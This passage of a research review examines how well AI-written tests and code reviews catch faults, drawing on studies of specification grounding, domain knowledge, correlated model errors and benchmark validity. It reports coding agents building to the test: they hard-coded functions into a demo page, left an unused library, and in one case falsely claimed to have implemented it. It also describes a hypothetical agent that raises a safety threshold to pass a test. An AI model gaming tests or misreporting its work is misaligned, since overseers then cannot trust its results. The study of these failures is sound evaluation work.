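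Tests tried about 93% of the true and false values, but only 38.8% of the empty inputs, 34.8% of the nulls and 23.8% of the negative numbers. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to what a model can infer. Both values of a true-or-false input are obvious, and a word or limit used in a comparison appears in the code. The code may not mention a missing object or a number that makes no sense, so the tester has to imagine one.

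The explanation is plausible, but the models also missed obvious cues. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.4 and Gemini tested the value exactly at a limit in only half the cases, and Qwen in a fifth. A prompt that listed the surviving mutants raised these figures to between 88% and 100%. It also raised GPT-5.4's use of null from 33% to 69%. Much of the weakness therefore comes from the prompts rather than the models' ability to write tests.

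The tests checked error handling even less. When the researchers emptied the blocks of code that handle errors, the tests detected the change only about 10% of the time. In safety-relevant software, these blocks often control what happens when a sensor fails or a connection drops.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. The analysis could not work out the value of 29.3% of the inputs, so the tests may have tried more cases than it counted. Not every case on the list is important, either, since some functions never receive a null in practice.

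Before measuring any of this, the researchers set aside 3,991 tests, most of which had failed to compile, failed to run properly or contained only a placeholder. In 623 of them (15.6%), the problem was a wrong assertion, meaning that the test's expected result disagreed with what the function did. These assertions are wrong only if the existing code is correct. The functions came from public repositories and may contain bugs, so some of the 623 tests may have been right.

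Testing more unusual inputs also requires expected results that can't be derived from the code. A model can easily add a negative dose or a missing patient weight to an infusion pump's tests, but somebody has to decide whether the pump should stop, sound an alarm or continue at the last safe rate.

### Giving the tester the rules

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, studied what happens when the tester knows such decisions. Their main experiments use small Python functions whose short descriptions leave out some edge cases. One function, `clamp`, forces a number into a range. Its full specification requires it to report an error if the lower limit is above the upper one, but the short description doesn't mention this. When a typical model-written draft was given the number 5 and a range from 10 to 0, it returned 10 instead of reporting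 an error.

Each trial had four steps:

1. A model wrote the function from the short description.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a fixed number of tests without seeing the function.
3. If any tests failed, a model used them to repair the function.
4. A hidden set of tests, which the researchers had written by hand, judged the final code.

Only the prompt in the second step changed. In the baseline, the tester got the short description and an instruction to include invalid inputs and boundary cases. In the other version, it also got the specification as a list of about five rules and wrote one test for each. Both versions had the same number of tests, but the baseline was allowed an extra round of repair.

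On the eight main functions, the share of final programs that were correct rose from 62% to 100%, a gain of 38 percentage points. The gain was the same whether Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 wrote the code. On four functions the researchers had held back, the share rose from 25% to 61%, a gain of 36 points. The gain was 28 points when OpenAI models did all the work and 19 points when Google models did.

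A list of rules brings structure as well as information, so Haeri and Ghelichi tried to separate the two. They used 30 faulty drafts of the main functions and counted how many the tests detected:

| What the tester received | Faulty drafts detected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Short description only | 0 |
| The same, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Short description, with an instruction to plan a list of behaviours first | 2 |
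| Short description, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and boundaries | 18 |
| Short description and the specification as a plain paragraph | 27 |
| Short description and the specification as a list, one test per rule | 30 |

Tests written from the specification in ordinary prose caught nearly every fault, while planning without the specification barely helped, so the information mattered far more than its format. The three faulty drafts that these tests missed all came from a function that divides a sum of money. The prose included the relevant rule, but the tester didn't write a test from it that would expose the fault.

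The rules also prevented false alarms. On three functions with trickier behaviour, the baseline tests rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while the tests based on rules never did. One of these functions converts a column number into Excel's column letters. In all three runs, the baseline tester assumed that column 0 should cause an error, but the reference program returns an empty string. Many programmers would probably have guessed the same, and some would prefer the error. Without the specification, the tester could not know which behaviour the program's owners wanted.

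The 33% comes from only three functions, but the pattern was even stronger in a comparison with software the researchers had not written. They asked models to recreate eight functions from Python's standard library under new names, and used the originals as the reference. The baseline tests rejected correct code 68% of the time, and the tests based on rules again had no false alarms.

Rules also protected the tester from faulty code. When the researchers showed the tester 24 faulty drafts before it wrote its tests, the baseline's detections fell from seven to none. With the rules, the tests still caught all 24. Konstantinou and colleagues, by contrast, found that a task description gave hardly any protection. The results probably differ because a general description can be consistent with what the faulty code does, whereas a rule such as "report an error if the lower limit is above the upper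 one" directly contradicts it.

### How far the result reaches

*The Specification as Quality Gate* used planted bugs, but in Haeri and Ghelichi's main experiments the models made the mistakes themselves, and the tester didn't know what they were. However, the researchers wrote both the rules and the hidden tests for the main functions, so they might have chosen edge cases that suited their method.

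To answer this objection, they added six tasks whose rules come mainly from published standards or common libraries, including the formats for internet addresses and ISBN book numbers. The tests based on rules detected every fault, and the baseline tests detected 32%. Combining eight sets of baseline tests raised that figure only to 52%, because the sets repeated the same obvious cases. Most of these rules are public and were probably in the model's training data, so a model can fail to apply a rule it may well have learned until someone mentions it.

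The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. When the researchers accessed the same Sonnet tester through a different service, the baseline tests caught all 30 faulty drafts, up from 18, so the advantage must depend on more than the rules in the prompt. A specification also adds little when the request is already complete. On HumanEval+, a public benchmark of well-described programming problems, the baseline tests detected 14 of 22 faulty programs and the tests based on rules detected 13.

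When Sonnet derived the rules from the short description, the resulting tests caught only 47% of the faulty drafts. The rules were accurate but mostly restated the description. For `clamp`, Sonnet wrote a rule for the harmless case where both limits are equal, but none for the case where the lower limit exceeds the upper.

The researchers then told the model to focus on errors and boundaries. Detection rose to 100%, but false alarms rose from 0% to 33% because the model had invented some of the rules. For example, it decided that a function for reading Roman numerals should reject lower-case letters, although the specification allows them. In this comparison, run through the second service, the baseline also caught every fault, with no false alarms. So having a model write the rules first was no better here than asking it to test the edge cases.

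People had to add or correct only five of the 38 rules to make the plain automatic specifications as effective as the human ones. According to the paper, deciding what should happen for column 0 "needs domain knowledge, not formatting".

In another experiment, Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs from the specifications. The number of faulty drafts detected fell from 30 to 6, while every remaining test was accurate. They call this graceful degradation and say that nothing breaks silently. That is true for researchers who know which rules they removed, but a team that had never heard of those rules would see correct tests, most of them passing, and no sign that anything was missing.

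These results are good evidence for writing tests from a specification, but they come from small functions whose rules somebody already knew. They do not show how to find an unwritten rule or notice that a written one is wrong. When the researchers added a wrong rule that allowed the fault, the tests still caught all 30 faulty drafts, but only because the list also included the correct rule. A reactor specification that wrongly set the threshold at 120 °C would not also include the correct threshold.

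## How much domain knowledge AI models supply

An engineer who knew the reactor would object to a specification that set its threshold at 120 °C, even if nothing else in the document contradicted that number. The fourth premise of the argument against relying on tests is that AI models cannot reliably raise such objections. How well they do so depends largely on how much other people have written about the relevant fact.

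Some domain facts are written about far more than others. Many programming textbooks explain leap years. Aviation authorities publish the minimum fuel an aircraft must have left when it lands, but few people outside aviation discuss it. No public text states how long one particular reactor goes on heating after a shutdown. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, cite research showing that a model's accuracy on factual questions rises with the number of relevant documents in its training data. They therefore expect models to do badly on tacit knowledge, by which they mean knowledge that people do not pass on to developers, for example because they don't realise they have it or struggle to put it into words.

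### Textbook bugs and specialist rules

The three planted-bug experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) roughly test this expectation. Each used five short Python functions with one bug apiece. AI reviewers examined every function five times without a specification. Zietsman also ran test scenarios written in advance to expose each bug, and the scenarios caught every bug.

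In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a leap-year check that forgets the exception for century years. Claude found all five in every run. In the second, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field:

| What the code did | What the field does | Runs in which Claude found the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Divided a yearly insurance premium by 365 in every year | Uses the actual number of days | 5 of 5 |
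| Applied one tax rate to the whole income | Applies each rate only to its own bracket | 5 of 5 |
| Scheduled aircraft maintenance when flying hours and flight cycles had both reached their limits | Schedules it when either has | 5 of 5 |
| Based a start-up's pool of staff share options on its value after an investment | Uses the value before the investment | 4 of 5 |
| Estimated an interest rate between two known ones on a straight line | Uses a logarithmic method | 0 of 5 |

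When Zietsman first ran this experiment, the descriptions inside the code stated the conventions, so the reviewer only had to notice that the code and its description disagreed. The table shows the results after Zietsman made the descriptions neutral. The code still contained clues to the three bugs that Claude always found. For instance, many programmers would question a fixed 365 without knowing anything about insurance.

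For the third experiment, Zietsman chose five more specialised rules and four reviewers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini, and Amazon Q, a coding assistant that ran the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the number of successful reviews out of five.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final fuel reserve of an aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
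| Hour at which the "gas day" begins in the natural gas trade | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes in a patient's record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The reviewers found the bug in 57 of the 100 reviews. Repeated reviews by the same model usually either all found the bug or all missed it, so asking that model again would seldom have helped.

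The fuel reserve error bears most directly on safety. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a jet must keep enough fuel for 30 more minutes of flight and a piston-engined aircraft enough for 45. The code swapped these numbers, which would leave a piston aircraft 15 minutes short. Gemini detected the swap in every run, while Codex, Amazon Q and Claude missed it every time. In all five runs, Claude's output also gave the swapped values as the correct ICAO rule. Zietsman suggests the mistake is tempting because people expect larger aircraft to need a larger reserve.

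None of the reviewers caught the error in the diagnosis codes. American hospitals record diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, where codes V00 to Y99 describe external causes, such as a fall or a road accident. The official guidelines don't allow one of these as the main diagnosis, because it describes what happened to the patient, not the resulting injury. Zietsman concludes that the rule was absent from the training data of every model tested. The experiment can't establish that, because the reviewers were asked to judge code and were never asked about the rule. Haeri and Ghelichi's testers also failed to apply published rules until someone mentioned them, although they had probably learned those rules. A reviewer that knows a rule but doesn't think of it still misses the bug, but in that case a better prompt might help.

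Small details affected the results. Amazon Q at first found the gas-day bug in all five runs, but in only two after Zietsman removed an unused line that imported a tool for calculating time differences. In one early run, Gemini opened the experiment's specification files before answering, so Zietsman had to repeat Gemini's reviews without giving it access to those files.

Zietsman describes the results as "directional, not statistically significant". Each experiment used only five functions, so choosing one bug differently could change the overall result. If a reviewer finds a bug in five out of five attempts, we can be 95% confident only that it finds that bug at least 55% of the time. Zietsman planted the bugs to test a hypothesis rather than taking them from real software. Every function contained a bug, so the experiments did not measure how often the reviewers would have objected to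 correct code. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested, and one may well know the fuel rule.

### The habits of one codebase

Even the diagnosis rule is public. Zietsman points out that no public experiment can test a rule that exists only in a company's internal documents, because publishing the experiment would publish the rule. Researchers can approximate such a test by using software so new that models have had little chance to learn it.

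*KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 131 functions from projects that use recent frameworks, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs build on. Models had to write each function from a description and pass the project's tests. Without the frameworks' documentation, ten models solved between 3% and 9% of the tasks, although the leading ones solved over 90% on HumanEval, a benchmark of general programming problems. *KOCO-BENCH* covers AI software, such as programs that retrieve documents for a chatbot, so it contains no safety rules.

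Access to the documentation made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.1% alone and 34.2% inside the coding agent Claude Code, which could search the project and the framework's documents and run its own code. On the document-retrieval tasks, the score rose from zero to 62.5%. The overall score gives the four groups of tasks equal weight, although the retrieval group has only eight tasks. If every function counts equally, the agent solved about 28%.

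*PRAXIS*, by a team that overlaps with the benchmark's, examines what the agents still lacked. The baseline was DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 19.1% in an agent program called OpenHands. When the researchers gave the agent all the existing code that each correct solution relied on, the score rose by a fifth, to about 23%. Adding summaries of what that code did improved the score by only 4.8% in relative terms.

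One failed task shows what was missing. The agent had to write a function that sets up a document-retrieval system. Its version ran without errors and failed every test, because it broke two conventions of the project:

- Another part of the project put each user's question into a standard template before converting it into numbers for the search. The stored documents had to go through the same template, or questions and documents would no longer match well.
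- The function had to register its language model in a shared list. Other parts of the program looked the model up there, and if they didn't find it, they used a default model without any warning.

These conventions were unwritten, but a patient reader could have worked them out from other parts of the code, so they were not strictly tacit. The agent never looked for them and submitted its work as finished.

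The remedy in *PRAXIS* is to have the agent practice on other functions in the same project. The researchers removed the contents of these functions and had the agent rewrite them. A tool ran each attempt and the original on the same inputs and reported any differences, and the agent revised its attempt up to three times. If it still failed, it could see the original. The agent then recorded what it had learned, and the system displayed these notes whenever the agent later opened the relevant code.

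| Agent program and model | Tasks solved without practice | Tasks solved with practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was not the strongest model available when the paper appeared. But GPT-5.5, a newer model, solved fewer tasks than DeepSeek-V3.2 without practice and improved much more with practice. Its general ability did not make up for the information it lacked, although it could use that information well once provided. The agent program also matters, since switching to SWE-agent raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by seven percentage points without any practice.

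Practice may also deserve less credit than *PRAXIS* gives it. When the agent skipped practice and derived its notes from the source code, its score still rose from 19.1% to 27.5%, about two-thirds of the way to the 32.1% it reached with practice. Much of the gain therefore came from showing the agent relevant notes when it needed them.

For safety-relevant software, the main limitation is that the agent needs correct code to practise on. The benchmark also depends on correct code, because Jiang and colleagues obtained the expected results for its function tests by running the projects' own code. If an agent practised on reactor software with a mistaken 120 °C threshold, it would learn to write 120 °C, and tests made the same way would pass it.

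### Giving the model the document

A rule that is published but obscure is easier to supply, because someone can give the model the text. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a programming language that physicists use for very long algebraic calculations. Working from memory, without the documentation, every frontier model in the evaluation scored 0% on a set of 100 tasks, even though FORM has been public for decades. Each model had only one attempt and saw no examples, so an agent that could run its code and read the error messages might have done better.

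Giving a model the relevant document does not always prevent mistakes. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write code to switch off a car's windscreen wipers when the bonnet opens, using the signal names from a published industry standard. Given a one-line request, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex all invented signals. Given a list of 20 real signals, they stopped inventing them but picked a similar signal for the wiper system instead of the one that controls the front wipers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 succeeded only when they also had a partly written program to complete and could correct their errors. Current models are far better programmers, but they could still confuse two nearly identical names in a standard if they know nothing else about the car.

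*Specification Before Generation* (2026) tested five frontier models from different vendors on 50 tasks from regulated fields, with and without the same 267-word specification text. The tasks involved money, time, access rights and requests that might arrive twice. For every model, the text reduced the kinds of defect that the study had named in advance, and it helped most where a model was weakest. Since the same text was used for all 50 tasks, it can only have contained general rules. The models could evidently follow these rules but had not applied them consistently without a reminder.

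### A false belief in three places

Claude's confidence about the fuel reserve matters more when a team asks it to write the function that calculates the reserve, write the tests and review both. If it believes that jets need 45 minutes, it may write 45 into the function, expect 45 in the tests and approve both. The function, tests and review would all agree, but the piston aircraft would still be 15 minutes short. Zietsman did not run this whole sequence, but the reviews show how the last step could go wrong.

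Konstantinou and colleagues got better tests from fresh sessions, in which the model had not seen the faulty code. Fresh sessions would not help with a false belief from training, because it is present in every session. Other models trained on much the same text may have it too.

Engineers call failures correlated if they occur together more often than they would by chance. For example, three pumps protect a plant well if they break down for unrelated reasons, but not if one flood can stop them all.

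### Programs that fail together

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed using the same idea for software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the majority decides the output. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Some researchers also hoped to save work on testing. They would assume an answer was right if two versions agreed on it, so nobody would have to calculate the expected result.

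All this depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Each of 27 students wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more, where its outputs were checked against those of a well-tested 28th program.

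Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of inputs with two or more failures if the programs had failed independently.

Knight and Leveson attribute two of the faults that students shared, despite working separately, to gaps in their understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in pure mathematics, but a computer keeps a limited number of digits, so two slightly different angles can have cosines that look equal. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of the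 points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and they forgot one of the two cases.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the original specification but AI instead of students. They had 23 models, run in five agent systems, each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance.

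Most of the failing programs had the same error. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be huge even though a much smaller one would contain them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies, so changing the language or vendor did not protect against it.

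The results also support using several versions. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including every one from Codex. Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three. Average failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting works well when only one program is wrong, but not when two of the three make the same mistake about circles.

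### What a second model adds

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how often each one misses a fault and on how strongly their misses are correlated. If the reviewers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))**

Take two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults:

| Correlation ρ | Faults that both miss |
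|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10.0% |

The two middle values come from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which uses the same formula to calculate the share of false claims that two models both accept. They had 15 open-weight models judge true and false statements, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family, such as two versions from one developer, and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for the same family. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. A more accurate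 second model may therefore be a better choice than one that is merely from another company.

These results concern statements rather than programs, but studies of code point the same way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. A vote among five solutions raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The problems had precise descriptions, so vague specifications can't explain most of the overlap in failures.

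Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a second model catches a smaller share of them.

However, models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a false belief. If several models lacked the same knowledge, they should get whole groups of related questions wrong. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for this pattern in the multiple-choice answers of 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model. There was only a marginal trace of any other pattern. Multiple-choice results are therefore weaker evidence of shared ignorance than the circle mistake,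 which researchers could see in the code.

### Rules that one programmer would not know

A fair comparison would include the usual alternative to a model, a programmer who knows one or two fields well, and not only an expert in each field. Few programmers know when the gas day begins, how to calculate the check digit in a ship's number and how much fuel a piston aircraft must keep in reserve. Every time, Gemini found the errors in the functions that used these three rules. Zietsman did not give the functions to human reviewers, but a typical programmer would probably have done worse.

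Models can also accurately answer questions about a large and fairly specialised body of rules. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. But it is hard to tell which model to believe. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the best single model. A vote among Zietsman's four reviewers would likewise have overruled Gemini on the fuel reserve.

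Instead of taking a vote, a team can look up the rule whenever reviewers disagree. The Swedish railway also responded to any disagreement with a precaution, by turning its signals red. For the fuel reserve, somebody would have checked the ICAO rules, where the answer takes a minute to find. This would not have helped with the diagnosis codes, because all four reviewers missed the error.

The fourth premise is therefore too broad. It is mostly wrong for widely published rules, and whether it holds for obscure ones depends on the model, the prompt and whether the model has access to the document. It does hold for facts that nobody has published, such as the eight seconds that the reactor keeps heating. A second or third model can't supply that figure either. A model could still request it, but the agent in the *PRAXIS* example never looked for the conventions it was missing.

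## What evaluations of AI-written code show about passing tests

Benchmarks such as *KOCO-BENCH* count a task as solved when the code passes a set of tests. If the tests miss something the user wanted, the score is too high. Jiawei Liu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with EvalPlus, which added many tests to HumanEval's programming problems. Some programs that passed the original tests failed the new ones, so the models' scores fell. But extra tests help only where someone has already stated exactly what the program should do. Later evaluations check passing code against other evidence, such as the judgment of the software's maintainers.

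### What maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, an agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as a success if it passes tests the agent has not seen.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these verdicts with human ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 patches from five models and 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted. Most of the models' patches had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from.

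The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although every one had already been merged into its project. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

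Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so a rejected patch doesn't necessarily behave wrongly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by the company Cognition that grades patches by maintainers' criteria as well as tests. One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see exactly the same text, but the patch failed the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

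The METR study also gave each model one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected patch. METR says it is not claiming a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may well do better. An earlier METR update, published in August 2025 and based on 18 larger tasks, similarly found that agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because of problems with its tests, formatting or general quality.

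Maintainers' judgements are also an imperfect measure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 respondents gave a lower rating if AI had written the change, and 21 gave a higher one. METR's reviewers did not know whether AI had written the code, so such a preference is unlikely to explain the gap in METR's results.

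Maintainers can also accept ineffective fixes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted fixes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In most cases the tests that came with a fix also passed on the original code, so they were no evidence that the fix worked. The Cognition benchmark checks for this by running the agent's tests on the original code and requiring them to fail.

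### A library that nothing used

Maintainers often judge code by conventions that a problem report doesn't mention. An agent can also neglect a requirement that its instructions state plainly, if no test checks it. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz studied this in *Building to the Test* (2026), running GitHub's coding agent Copilot CLI with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

The agents had to rebuild a Microsoft web page table, with rows that users can sort and select, for a programming framework called Angular. The original works with another framework, React. The agents had its complete code as their specification, so nobody had to interpret a vague description. The instructions asked for a library of "standalone, reusable building blocks" that other programs could use.

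To check the result, the researchers wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a browser and compare its behaviour with the original's. A library shows nothing on the screen by itself, so these tests need a demonstration page that uses it. Each agent worked three times under each of three conditions:

- It had no access to the tests.
- It could run them whenever it liked, with a warning to treat them as an aid and not as the goal.
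- It could run them without that warning, and with looser instructions in general.

An agent that ran the tests saw their names and which ones failed, but not their code. Afterwards the researchers checked whether the library provided selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation, and whether the demonstration page used each of them.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with a missing or unused library function |
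|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 each time | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221 and 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 each time | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221 to 222 | 3 of 3 |

In seven of the twelve runs with access, the agent put at least one of the four functions directly into the demonstration page, and the library either lacked that function or contained an unused version of it. In the GPT-5.5 run that scored 161, the agent never ran the tests and delivered a genuine but incomplete library, as the agents without access did.

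The researchers confirmed the finding by emptying the unused library functions, a very large mutation. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. When the researchers made the same change to a library that the page did use, 12 of the 29 failed. The problem wasn't apparent from the agents' own reports. One GPT-5.5 run reported at the end that it had implemented the library, including sorting, selection and resizing, but it had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

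Access to the tests also helped a great deal. Without it, the agents left between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours missing or wrong, and their own unit tests had not detected these failures. Removing access would therefore be a poor remedy. The warning seems to have helped Claude, but three runs per condition are too few to be sure, and other instructions changed at the same time. Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is among other agents and tasks.

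In this case, the missing requirement was written in the instructions for every run. The same thing could happen in the reactor software. Suppose the specification requires the program to read its threshold from a settings file, which the engineers update when equipment changes, but the tests check only that the valve closes at 110 °C. An agent could write 110 into the code, ignore the settings file and still pass the tests. If the slower valve from the earlier example were installed and heating continued for 10 seconds instead of 8, the engineers would lower the setting to 106 °C, but the program would still close the valve at 110 °C.

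### Tests that reject safer code

Tests can also fail code that does what the user wanted. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months, but OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, and others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Even reviewers looking specifically for bad tests can disagree about what is wrong with them. Five engineers reviewed every task that an automated filter had flagged, and for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main problem they named most often was overly weak tests. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher put this share at 4.1%.

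When a test checks for behaviour that the task doesn't state, that behaviour may be the less safe option. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, came across this while testing whether models write more secure code if they first receive a list of security requirements. For each task, software selected the requirements, without using any information about the benchmarks' tests, from a manual Farinha had written.

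On 59 short Python tasks, the list raised the share of programs that passed every security test from 44% to 78%. In another benchmark, where models write the server side of web applications, the share of working applications that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%, though with only 28 tasks the increase could be due to chance. Like Haeri and Ghelichi's experiments with testers, these results suggest that models can apply many rules once they are told them.

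But the share of programs that were both secure and functionally correct did not rise significantly on either benchmark, largely because the stricter code failed ordinary tests. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, and the test tried to register a user with the password "pass1". Another would not start because the benchmark supplied a secret key of only 11 characters. A third rejected a login request because it contained the user's name, a field that isn't in the specification for that request. The task descriptions had not indicated that the tests would use these inputs.

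Among the Python programs, 23 passed every security test only when the model had the list, and 17 of these failed at least one functional test. Farinha examined the causes:

| Cause of the functional failure | Programs |
|---|---|
| The code enforced a security requirement that the test did not expect | 7 |
| The test demanded a detail that the task did not state | 4 |
| The code did not run as the test intended | 4 |
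| The code was wrong | 2 |

The code in the first row is less clearly right than it seems. Farinha could cite a published source against the test in only one of the seven cases, which concerned encrypted connections. The other six rest on practices he considers defensible, but no standard sets a value for them. He also made these judgments alone, about requirements from his own manual, after seeing the results. The study is therefore good evidence that tests contain unstated values, but weaker evidence that those values are mistakes.

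One task shows a different weakness, in how the results were judged. The program had to calculate numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. A security test asked for the number at position 10¹⁵ and expected the program to guard against endless calculation. The version written with the requirements refused within a fifth of a second, while the other ran until the test system stopped it after a minute. A language model judged the results and passed both. The safer version refused any position above 100,000, but this limit was unjustified. The model that wrote the code chose it, since no requirement mentioned a number.

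Resolving such a conflict in favour of the test is dangerous in safety-relevant software. A tester who needs an ordinary operating temperature for the reactor might carelessly pick 112 °C and expect the valve to stay open. The correct function would fail that test, and an agent told to make every test pass could then raise the threshold to 113 °C.

### A correction factor of 0.27

The closest documented parallel to a threshold without a justification comes from cosmology. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how Nguyen, a physicist at the University of Tokyo, supervised Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions while it wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster.

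The tests were much better than those in most of the studies so far. They existed before the code and compared every function with an established program called CLASS-PT. Nguyen's instructions also required the tests to cover several cosmologies, meaning different assumed values for quantities such as the amount of matter in the universe. The instructions allowed "no fudge factors", so if a result was off by even 0.2%, the agent had to find the real error rather than adjust a number until the test passed.

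Nguyen recorded 15 problems. The agent solved ten of them by itself, including wrong grid spacing, incomplete tables of coefficients and a matrix stored in the wrong order. In each case a test showed a clear discrepancy, and the agent compared intermediate results with the reference until it found the source. Nguyen sped up two more by noticing that a result had the wrong size. The other three needed a physicist. These totals involve some judgment, since Nguyen considers any count from 13 to 15 defensible and relied partly on memory to decide who had solved what.

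The largest problem took up 33 sessions. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint preferred distance between galaxies, which later movements of matter have blurred. In measurements, the blurring is stronger along the line of sight than across it, because astronomers work out a galaxy's distance from the colour of its light, which also depends on the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us. The agent had chosen a design in which the blurring was the same in every direction. Six of the program's nine outputs were wrong by 8% to 86%, and whenever the agent adjusted a coefficient to improve one output, another got worse.

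Nguyen suggested in general terms that the design might be at fault, but the agent defended it and carried on. When Nguyen named the missing idea, that the blurring depends on direction, the agent rebuilt the calculation in one session and the errors fell to 1% or 2%. The information had been available to the agent since its first sessions, when it surveyed the relevant part of CLASS-PT.

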